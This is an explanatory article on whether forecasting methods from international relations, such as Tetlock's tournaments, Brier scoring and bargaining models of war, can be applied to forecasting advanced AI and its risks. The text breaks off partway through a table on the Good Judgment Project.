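# Can forecasting methods from international relations be applied to risks from advanced AI?

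## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

International relations is the academic study of how states deal with one another, including war, alliances, borders and the spread of weapons. Since the 1980s, some researchers have tried to measure how well people can predict these things. They have asked experts and amateurs for probabilities and checked the answers against events, in a few cases 25 years later. Others have fitted statistical models to records of past wars, modelled the bargaining between governments, or had people role-play governments. Forecasts about advanced AI are more recent, and few of the important ones can be checked yet. The results of forecasts about world politics may therefore help in judging how far to trust forecasts about AI.

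The main doubts about expert prediction and the main programmes for scoring it both came from international relations. The historian John Lewis Gaddis and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave reasons to doubt long-range political forecasts, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored large numbers of experts' probability estimates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe two camps. Sceptics hold that skill at forecasting world politics is negligible or vanishes within a few years. Optimists, whom Tetlock calls "meliorists", hold that forecasters can show measurable skill on some parts of world politics, and expect that skill to vary by topic.

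### The AI targets

"When will advanced AI arrive?" combines at least three questions. The first is when a system with a given capability will first exist, probably inside the company that built it. The second is how such systems will affect output, jobs or the balance of power once people use them widely. The third is whether they will cause a catastrophe, with human extinction as the extreme case.

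An AI capability can arrive long before its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked. It gives the example of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

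Sarma and colleagues note that a system well short of general intelligence might be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research. Surveys usually ask about catastrophe separately from AI's capabilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked when machines would outperform people and, separately, how likely advanced AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

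The names forecasters use for their targets do not follow these distinctions. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system need not resemble a human mind or match people at most things. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up technology enough, even if it were useless for anything else.

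Karnofsky thought that definition left a great deal to judgment and added a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- A technology that is itself centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of the transition.

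The jobs condition is about what AI *can* do, while the original definition is about what it brings about, so a forecast for a given year could be right under one and wrong under the other. Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

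*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a looser term that mostly describes capability. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions used in forecasting and industry. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another definition requires the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, divided into ten domains; GPT-4 scores 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scores 57%. The list also includes transformative AI, which shows how easily a forecast of one thing can be mistaken for a forecast of another.

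In September 2026 the looseness became a practical problem. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Huang and Brockman would therefore judge a forecast of "AGI by 2026" to be right, Bach would judge it wrong, and Agüera y Arcas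 would say it was years too late.

*High-level machine intelligence* has had two meanings. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues use it for something much more demanding, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they tell respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach the older wording to results that Grace and colleagues obtained with the newer one. Grace and colleagues also asked about *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents' estimates for this were decades later, even though the two events should be nearly the same.

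### Turning a target into a question

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a stated event, usually with a deadline. Resolving the question means checking whether the event happened and recording yes or no. Good question writers aim for questions that pass what Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what they meant.

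They asked, for example, how likely each country on a list was to officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. India had exploded a device in 1974 but had made no such declaration, so its case was still open when they asked in 1988. If they had asked which countries *could* build a bomb, the answer for India would already have been yes.

Questions about AI also have to be narrowed to something that can be settled. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when developers will announce the first general AI system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the question for a prediction market. One criterion is that the system can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the participants and try hard to tell the machine from a human. Judges can settle whether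 a system passes, but it could pass without changing the economy much. Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms cannot avoid this narrowing, and that it probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, since a narrower definition is easier to meet.

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases. The base rate depends on which cases are chosen for this set, called the reference class. Tetlock and colleagues asked about 21 candidates for nuclear status in 1988 and 21 in 1997. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for five of the 42 questions, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about all 200 or so states each time, the same five would have given a base rate of about 1%. They left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji because including them would have made the event look rarer without adding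 any information about countries such as Pakistan.

The choice matters even more for transformative AI. Karnofsky argues that a transition on this scale has precedents, since two have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300 or so. He does not turn this into a rate, but two in 10,000 years is about a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period, and one in 300 years is between 6% and 7%. The shorter window is suspect because it begins roughly when the transition it counts does. The longer one gives the same weight to millennia in which hardly anybody did research. Both also treat AI as one more draw from a very small set of past transitions, which is the point in dispute.

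### Scoring

The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Squaring the gap between f and x removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If the score were the unsquared gap, forecasting 70% would give an average score of 0.42 and forecasting 100% would give 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the score. With the squared gap, the expected score is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is lowest at f = 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

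The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. It penalizes overconfidence more than the Brier score does because it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
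| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If a forecaster gives an event a 99% chance instead of 90% and it does not happen, the Brier penalty rises by about a fifth and the logarithmic penalty doubles. A wrong forecast of 0% or 100% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset, so Tetlock and colleagues changed every 0 to 0.01 and every 1 to 0.99 before they applied the logarithmic rule. The choice of rule helps less with rare catastrophes, because forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both get nearly perfect scores under either rule if the catastrophe does not happen.

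An average Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of the events: of all the things a forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten should happen. Discrimination is skill at giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that do not. (Tetlock and colleagues call the measured quantity "resolution", which invites confusion with the settling of a question.)

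Take 100 questions of which 10 come out yes. A forecaster who knows the base rate and says 10% to everything has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and scores 0.09. Another picks out 20 questions and gives them 40%, and 8 of them happen; she gives the other 80 a probability of 2.5%, and 2 of those happen. Her calibration is also perfect, but she has told likely cases from unlikely ones, and her score is 0.0675. The general formula is

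Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − discrimination

where b is the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of the events that received it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. For the second forecaster that makes 0 + 0.09 − 0.0225.

The middle term depends only on the questions. Someone who answered "0%" to all 100 would score 0.10, which looks good next to 0.25 but reflects only the knowledge that the events are rare. So a Brier score means little unless it is compared with other people's scores on the same questions, or with the score of a simple rule such as "nothing changes".

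Discrimination can also describe how far ahead someone can see. Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied superforecasters, generalists selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, which are contests with precisely worded questions and scores at the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events from non-events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days.

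### What "applying" a method could mean

A claim that a forecasting method from international relations works for AI might be about people, a procedure, or data, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim about people is that those who forecast wars and elections well will stay accurate when the subject is AI. Testing it requires the same people's scores on both subjects, preferably over similar spans of time. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Knowing the subject may not be enough either. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, might lack forecasting skill. Forecasters can now be AI systems too, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that these equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It also reports that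 an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Switching to conditional questions changes the form of the question, which is a smaller change than switching from elections to transformative AI.

A forecasting procedure might help with AI questions even if the best geopolitical forecasters had no advantage on them. Examples include writing questions that pass the clairvoyance test, starting from a base rate, and averaging many people's answers. Testing this would require comparing forecasts that people made with and without the procedure on the same AI questions. Some procedures also work only under certain conditions. Tetlock and colleagues explain that plain averaging works when forecasters know roughly the same things and differ mostly by random error, because the errors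 cancel. If each forecaster knows something different, it is better to consider how far each has moved from a shared starting point, which in practice is often the base rate. That method is harder to use when nobody agrees on the base rate.

The claim about data is that researchers could fit a statistical model to AI as they do to armed conflict. Researchers fit a conflict model to many country-years, some with fighting and most without, and then test it out-of-sample, on cases they didn't use to build it. A statistical model of AI would also need many comparable cases with known outcomes, enough to hold some back for testing. The number of cases depends on what is being forecast. Laboratories release new AI models, with new test scores, within weeks of one another, but Karnofsky lists two past transitions on the scale of the industrial revolution.

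## Arguments about whether world politics can be forecast, applied to AI

More cases would help statistical forecasting, but some scholars think world politics would stay hard to forecast even with plenty of them. As Collins explains in *Why prediction is pointless*, Tetlock sorts these sceptics by what they think makes forecasting hard. Ontological sceptics think the difficulty lies in the world itself, where a small accident early in a process can decide how it ends. Psychological sceptics think the human mind is badly suited to finding whatever order exists. Better forecasters, including AI systems, could prove psychological sceptics wrong, but ontological sceptics would expect them to fail too. Jervis, the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Erik Gartzke make mainly ontological arguments, which apply to AI only if its development works in the way they describe.

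### A missed turning point

Gaddis based his case on one surprise, the end of the Cold War. In "International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War" (1992), he asked why a field that had spent decades trying to become scientific had not foreseen it. He concluded that the scientific approach seemed to forecast no better than the old-fashioned methods it was meant to replace. Kitchen (2010), in *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, calls the failure almost universal and adds that the field's theories did not appear to explain the event either.

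One miss cannot show that forecasting is impossible. Someone who in 1985 gave the Cold War a 5% chance of ending within five years could still have been well calibrated, despite being surprised in 1990, and nobody can score a theorist who gave no probability. Critics who look back also tend to pick the events that surprised everyone. Gaddis's evidence does support the smaller claim that theories built during a long stable period gave little warning that it was ending.

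Forecasts that extend recent trends in AI have the same weakness, because they assume that whatever drove recent progress will continue to drive it. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in a large expert survey moved 13 years earlier between two rounds held only a year apart. Either AI progressed faster than the researchers expected, or their earlier dates contained little information.

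### Predicting discoveries

Popper's argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) would apply even to a field with a good forecasting record. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people come to know, and nobody can predict that by scientific methods. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper thought a calculating machine could not predict its own future results either.

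Popper accepted that scientists can predict what will happen if certain conditions hold. Astronomers can also predict eclipses unconditionally, centuries ahead, because the solar system is nearly isolated and repeats itself. Popper thought that human societies lack both properties, and he called unconditional long-range claims about them prophecy.

The first premise is true of AI, which is a product of research. The second is true of the content of a discovery but less clearly so of the pace of progress. Nobody in 2015 could have written down the design of a 2025 model, but a forecaster can use scaling laws to estimate how well a larger model will perform without knowing what it will have learned. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Sarma and colleagues note that these relationships have held over several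 orders of magnitude.

How much Popper's argument matters for AGI therefore depends on an unsettled technical question. If larger versions of present systems are enough, the date depends mostly on money, chips and data, which forecasters can at least measure. If AGI needs a new idea, its date is the date of a discovery, which Popper said nobody could predict. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of this second view, in which present systems could not invent the design that would replace them, so a human would have to think of it. Even on the first view, the scaling laws could hold and still be of little use if one of the inputs ran out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, and researchers do not yet know whether machine-generated text can fully replace it.

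### System effects

Jervis was concerned more with how actors affect one another than with new knowledge. His book *System Effects* (1997) argues that in a connected world actions always have consequences that nobody intended or could predict. Jervis calls a group of things a system when a change in some of them, or in their relations, produces changes elsewhere, and when the whole behaves differently from its parts. In one of the book's examples, the effect of a treaty between two countries depends on how it affects all other countries. A third country may feel threatened and look for allies of its own, which could leave the two signatories less safe than before.

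Some consequences also arrive late or become far larger than their cause. Jervis's book can be summed up as "we can never do merely one thing". In *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, Monteiro (2012) concludes that if no action has only one effect, scholars cannot study one cause in isolation. That is a problem for any forecast of the form "if the government does X, Y will follow".

People's ideas make prediction even harder. In *System effects and the problem of prediction* (2012), his introduction to a journal issue about Robert Jervis's book *System Effects*, Jeffrey Friedman points out that each actor chooses what to do by guessing how others will respond, and the others respond according to their own reading of the situation. An observer may know everything about each side's weapons and still not know how each government interprets them.

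Jervis himself did not conclude that prediction was hopeless. In 2012 he called his approach's stance towards it ambiguous, although he sounded more pessimistic than in 1997 and suggested that where people cannot foresee what will happen, it may be better not to try.

AI development meets Jervis's definition of a system at the level of decisions by governments and developers, including decisions to fund training runs, but not within a single run. Suppose a government restricts exports of advanced chips to slow a rival. The rival may fall behind, but it may also build its own chip industry or learn to train models with less computing power. Developers in the first country may speed up or relax depending on which of these they expect. A forecaster who considers only the missing chips will miss most of these effects. While a training run is under way, however, the developer's rivals have little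 influence on it, because the model's test scores depend on the computing power, the data and the method.

Systems can also stabilize themselves, which gives an advantage to forecasters who understand how. For example, when states join forces against the strongest state, they make it less likely that any one state will dominate. Competition between AI developers might similarly stabilize total spending, since the others can take on the customers and researchers of a company that pulls back. But this effect isn't reliable, because the same investors fund several of these companies and could lose confidence in all of them at once.

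Feedback could be much stronger if AI systems took over most of AI research. The output of the research would then become its main input, and small differences in speed would add up. Sarma and colleagues describe three positions: progress that speeds up gradually and in public view, a burst of progress inside laboratories before outsiders notice, and slow progress limited by hardware, data or theory. They also point out that a rising share of automated research does not prove that research is getting faster, because developers may need the extra automation just to keep up their present pace. So even a forecaster with good figures on automation would not know whether progress was about to speed up or slow down.

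### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, made a narrower and more exact argument than Jervis did. He began with a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the settlement the war would produce, yet they sometimes fail to.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it and pays $20 in costs, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. If A is stronger and has a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 to A and $10 to B, which still leaves a $40 range of deals that both prefer to war. As long as both sides can see how strong A is, its strength affects how they would divide the money but doesn't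 explain why they would fight.

Fearon's main answer was that each state knows things its rival doesn't, such as how much suffering it would accept, and has a reason to lie about them. A state that dreads war can get a better deal by looking eager for it. Suppose state A makes a demand of state B, and only B knows how much fighting would hurt it. The more A demands, the more it gains if B gives in, but the more likely B is to fight instead. War breaks out when A has overestimated how much B wants to avoid it.

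Gartzke then asked whether an observer could tell when A was about to make this mistake. Say a scholar discovers that states with a certain kind of government are tougher than they look. If A can see this too, it will demand less from such states, and the kind of government will stop predicting war. Because A's demand takes into account everything A can see, the mistake that leads to war has to come from something A could not see, and an observer with the same information cannot see it either. This is why Gartzke's title is "War Is in the Error Term": the error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables leave unexplained. He compares this with share prices, which already reflect what investors know, so only news can move them.

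His argument still allows peace to be predicted. Most pairs of states have no serious quarrel or cannot reach each other, so an observer can safely rule out war between them. A model that does this will have an impressive overall record because most cases are easy. But it may still fail at the more useful task of telling which crises will end in war and which will end in a deal.

In the 1999 proof, the chance of war in such a crisis came out at exactly 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, showed that this was an error. The proof had A aim its demand at an average opponent, which overlooks the fact that A pays for a war as well. A state that takes its own costs into account asks for less. Let A's cost be *a*, which both sides know, and let B's cost be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum *C*. With even odds of winning, A's best demand is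 50 + (C − a)/2, and

chance of war = (C − a) / 2C

unless *a* is larger than *C*, in which case A asks for no more than half and there is no war. With *C* at $50, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of war to A | A's best demand | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $75 | 50% |
| $20 | $65 | 30% |
| $40 | $55 | 10% |
| $50 | $50 | 0% |

The correction seems to damage the original argument more than its brief presentation suggests. Both sides know A's cost, so by the 1999 reasoning it should not help anyone predict war. In the corrected model it does, and an observer who could measure it would know that some crises are three times as likely as others to end in war. Coletta and Gartzke draw a more discouraging lesson, that researchers cannot measure these costs well and that the chance of war also depends on the range of costs B might have, which may vary with A's. Without knowing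 A's cost or B's range, researchers have no single rate of war to test the model against.

The remaining limit is on certainty. An observer who correctly gives each of ten crises a 30% chance of war can't say which of them will end in war, but calibration requires only that the probabilities be right.

The argument also depends on leaders being right on average. Gartzke compares them to an archer who has learned to correct for every regular influence, such as the pull of the bow, so his arrows scatter around the target. If leaders kept making the same mistake, an outsider who noticed it could predict better than they do. Fearon had also accepted this possibility.

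### Private information in AI

Two AI developers, or two governments, could be in a similar position to A and B. Each might prefer to slow down and test its systems for longer if the other did too. Each knows its own unreleased models but can only guess at its rival's. Each also has reasons to mislead. A developer may exaggerate its lead to attract investors, or play down what it has built to avoid alarming regulators. If they fail to agree, the cause may be something that neither they nor any forecaster could have known beforehand.

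Sarma and colleagues say that AI laboratories privately hold the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, including internal productivity figures and records of changes to their code. Much of the public evidence comes from what researchers at those laboratories say about themselves, and their employers benefit if AI's contribution looks large. Each laboratory may hesitate to share its figures if others do not, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators' attention.

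Still, how much private information hinders forecasting depends on the question. Outsiders would find it hard to forecast whether a company already has a model with a given ability, but the company's own staff could easily answer. An auditor or a disclosure rule could give outsiders the answer, so they would not need to forecast it, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories could share such data through a trusted consortium. The outcome of a race is harder to forecast because no participant knows everything that matters. Even someone who had seen inside one laboratory would lack private information about its rivals.

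Gartzke's argument assumes that the participants are right on average, which is doubtful for AI. Governments have had centuries of wars and crises to learn from, but neither they nor AI companies have been through a race to build advanced AI. They may all err in the same direction, for example by overestimating their rivals, and an outsider who noticed this could in principle forecast better than they do. But the outsider has no past races to learn from either, so this objection weakens Gartzke's argument without helping forecasters much.

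Advanced AI may also enlarge an exception that Gartzke treats as minor. Some states fight because a rival is growing stronger and they don't trust it to keep today's bargain once it has the upper hand. Gartzke thinks such wars are rare because they tend to continue until one side can no longer fight, and that prospect pushes states to make a deal. A state that believed a rival was a few years from a decisive lead in AI might have a stronger reason to act early. It would base that belief partly on things others can also observe, such as chip supplies and data centres, so these wars might be more predictable than the kind in Gartzke's model. This is only a possibility, since no government is known to have started a war because it feared a rival's lead in AI.

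### Pockets of predictability

Tetlock and the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Richard Herrmann replied to Jervis in 2012, in the same journal issue in which Jervis returned to his book. They accepted that system effects exist but denied that these make everything equally unpredictable. They argued that some pockets of predictability remain, and that a forecaster who understands system effects may be able to enlarge them. They advised researchers to ask questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, where an event initially seems to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

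Very easy and very hard questions cannot separate good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock and colleagues give the identity of the American president 25 years from now as a question that everyone will fail, which would give sceptics an easy win. At the other extreme, it took no special insight in the 1990s to see that North Korea was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. For long-range tests they therefore recommend "slow-motion variables", such as national borders, which change in more than 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. They compare the forecaster to a structural engineer who cannot say when a particular house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk grows with the slope, the soil and the storms. When they later scored forecasts of this sort, specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, which gave both sceptics and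 their opponents some support.

The advice is about which questions let forecasters show skill, and the most important questions may not be among them. If a forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance, the question falls well outside the zone, no matter how important the answer is.

Some trends in AI are also fairly predictable. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, because the first follows from the economics of hardware and the second reflects the decisions of people risking their own money. Data centres that will open next year are also already under construction. But computing power is predictable because it has grown at a fairly steady rate, whereas borders are predictable because they seldom move, and steady growth is less likely to last. If spending doubles every year, the sixth year's bill is 32 times the first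 year's, and at some point investors will refuse to pay it. A forecast of computing power two years ahead may therefore deserve more confidence than one 20 years ahead.

Each step away from the inputs adds uncertainty. Computing power is necessary for a capable model but does not guarantee one, and Sarma and colleagues rate the continuation of scaling laws as only a medium-strength signal. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training for that test, so a correct forecast of the score may be a poor guide to the model's practical usefulness. Sarma and colleagues put more trust in the shift towards earlier dates in AGI forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models. That trust seems generous, because elsewhere in the same review they warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If so, the agreement between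 methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

Release dates depend on all of these inputs and then on a decision by a few executives. The systems argument matters most for accidents, which can happen even when each part works as intended. The engineer's approach seems the most promising here, because a forecaster may be able to estimate how many accidents a year of wider use will bring without being able to predict when any of them will happen. The size of accidents is harder to forecast, as it is with wars.

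Some questions about AI seem to be of middling difficulty. Sarma and colleagues propose events that should make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Outsiders could check the first by running a test. The second might be a good question, but outsiders could not resolve it without the laboratories' own records.

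### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people, unlike one about an eclipse, can affect the outcome by changing what people do. This effect, called reflexivity, can make the forecast come true or fail.

Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that helped to make itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. According to Sarma and colleagues, the industry's trade association used this trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned their research around it. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep up with the trend. Chipmakers need other companies' machines and materials to be ready at the same time,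 and a public forecast gave them all the same date to aim for.

Forecasts of AGI may work in a similar way by attracting money and talent to the companies that promise it. But chipmakers had a measurable target and a fairly clear idea of the next step, while AI companies do not agree on what AGI is. If Popper's argument applies, optimism will bring forward spending on larger data centres but may not speed up the discovery of any new ideas that AGI requires.

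Accurate forecasts are also harder to interpret when they can affect the outcome. If a forecaster says that computing power will grow tenfold, and investors believe her and fund that growth, her good score reflects her influence on them as well as her forecasting skill.

Warnings can have the opposite of their intended effect. Tetlock and colleagues discuss experts who believed that nuclear deterrence was fragile, meaning that it could easily break down. If these experts were right, governments might have reacted by speeding up their own weapons programmes, or by supporting disarmament and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Because the same danger could lead to more nuclear states or fewer, a forecaster who correctly identified it could still mispredict how many there would be.

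If people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that experts gain from exaggerating the dangers they study, since danger makes their expertise more valuable. So when an expert predicts a disaster and none occurs, she may have helped prevent it, exaggerated the risk, or judged the risk correctly even though the disaster happened not to occur. Her Brier score is the same in each case. Conditional questions help a little, because a forecaster can give one probability of an accident if developers add a certain safeguard and another if they don't. But only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored.

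Developers can also change a date for reasons unrelated to any forecast. Executives might pause training after an accident, or shelve a finished model because it failed a safety test. Outsiders would be unlikely to predict either decision if the company kept the accident or the test results secret.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in October, and a forecaster gives a 90% chance that it will be public by the end of that month. If the company finishes the model but shelves the release, her Brier score will be 0.81, and data on chips or spending would not have helped her predict that decision. The same 90% forecast would have scored 0.01 if the question had been whether the company would build the model by then. A pause in training, however, can delay both a model's completion and its release. A two-week pause could decide a question about the current quarter but would hardly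 matter to a forecast for 2035.

Developers can falsify a forecast about harm more easily than a forecast about capability. Suppose the company warns that its next model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, and restricts access to it in response. The restrictions might stop anyone from using the model for an attack, but they would not make it less capable of one. To falsify the forecast about capability, the company would have to change or stop the training.

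## Forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions

Tetlock's first large study gave the sceptics their best-known evidence. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to estimate the chances of future events, and he collected about 29,000 predictions. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The topics included the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between states (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Looking up to five years ahead from 1988, for example, the experts had to judge whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015).

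For most questions, the three possible answers were that a quantity would stay about the same, go up or go down. This let Tetlock compare the experts with very simple rules. The crudest gave each answer a one-third chance, as if choosing at random. Another used each answer's base rate as its probability, and a third extrapolated the country's recent trend. He also fitted statistical models that predicted each quantity from its earlier values.

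The experts in Tetlock's study did better on discrimination than a baseline that gave every outcome equal probability, but worse on calibration, because their probabilities were too extreme. Tetlock found no area in which they clearly beat rules that extended past trends, and statistical models did better than those rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who answered the same questions.

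In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the experts beat chance most easily on questions about one year ahead, and that their accuracy approached chance at three to five years. The popular summary that experts are no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee is therefore roughly true of the average expert at the longer ranges and exaggerated otherwise. It also leaves out that the experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many small ideas, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea.

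The study also did not show how well people can forecast when they try their hardest, because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity and their forecasts could not affect their reputations. People who cite the study as proof that the world is unpredictable have to explain why simple statistical models beat the experts. The models' success means that events had some order the experts missed, as psychological sceptics, but not ontological sceptics, would expect.

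### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a forecasting tournament in 2011. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities, using any method they liked. The agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of oil to changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock and Gardner write that its lead was so large that IARPA dropped the other groups after two years. The project then continued until 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project's part of the tournament involved over 9,000 participants and 600 questions.

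Most of the published experiments come from the first two years, when 199 questions closed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people began the first year and 1,648 the second. All of them had a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests, and 83% were men, so they were not a representative sample of the public. The project paid them a flat fee regardless of accuracy, but it showed the best scores on leader boards.

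The researchers assigned participants to different conditions at random, because people who choose to take training may be keener than the rest and do better even without it. In the first year, some people got no training, some learned to imagine and question scenarios, and some learned to reason about probabilities. The probability lesson took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Separately, some participants worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, some joined teams, and some traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts on an event and the price serves as its probability.

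Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The scores below are from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, the result is twice the score used so far, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5.

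| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training helped people who worked alone at every stage, but in teams it made a clear difference only in the middle weeks, so the effects of training and teamwork overlap and can't simply be added. The comparison is also rough, because participants chose which questions to answer and these averages do not correct for difficulty. When Mellers and colleagues corrected for difficulty, training and teamwork still improved accuracy. In the project's later analysis of people who worked alone, training improved scores by 10% to 12% in the first two years and by 6% to 7% in the last two.

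The superforecasters were the top 2% of the first year's participants. The researchers took 60 people, five from each condition, and put them into five elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they held their lead two years in a row. If luck had produced their first-year scores, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. In the table, their forecasts from the first week are about as good as those that untrained people working alone made in the last week.

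It is harder to say why the superforecasters were so good. They had talent, but they also had talented teammates and a flattering title. They also updated much more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 on ordinary teams. The experiment can't separate these causes because it didn't randomly assign some of the top 2% to stay on ordinary teams for comparison. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and wonder how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title.

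They give these rough sizes for the project's main steps:

| Step | Comparison | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
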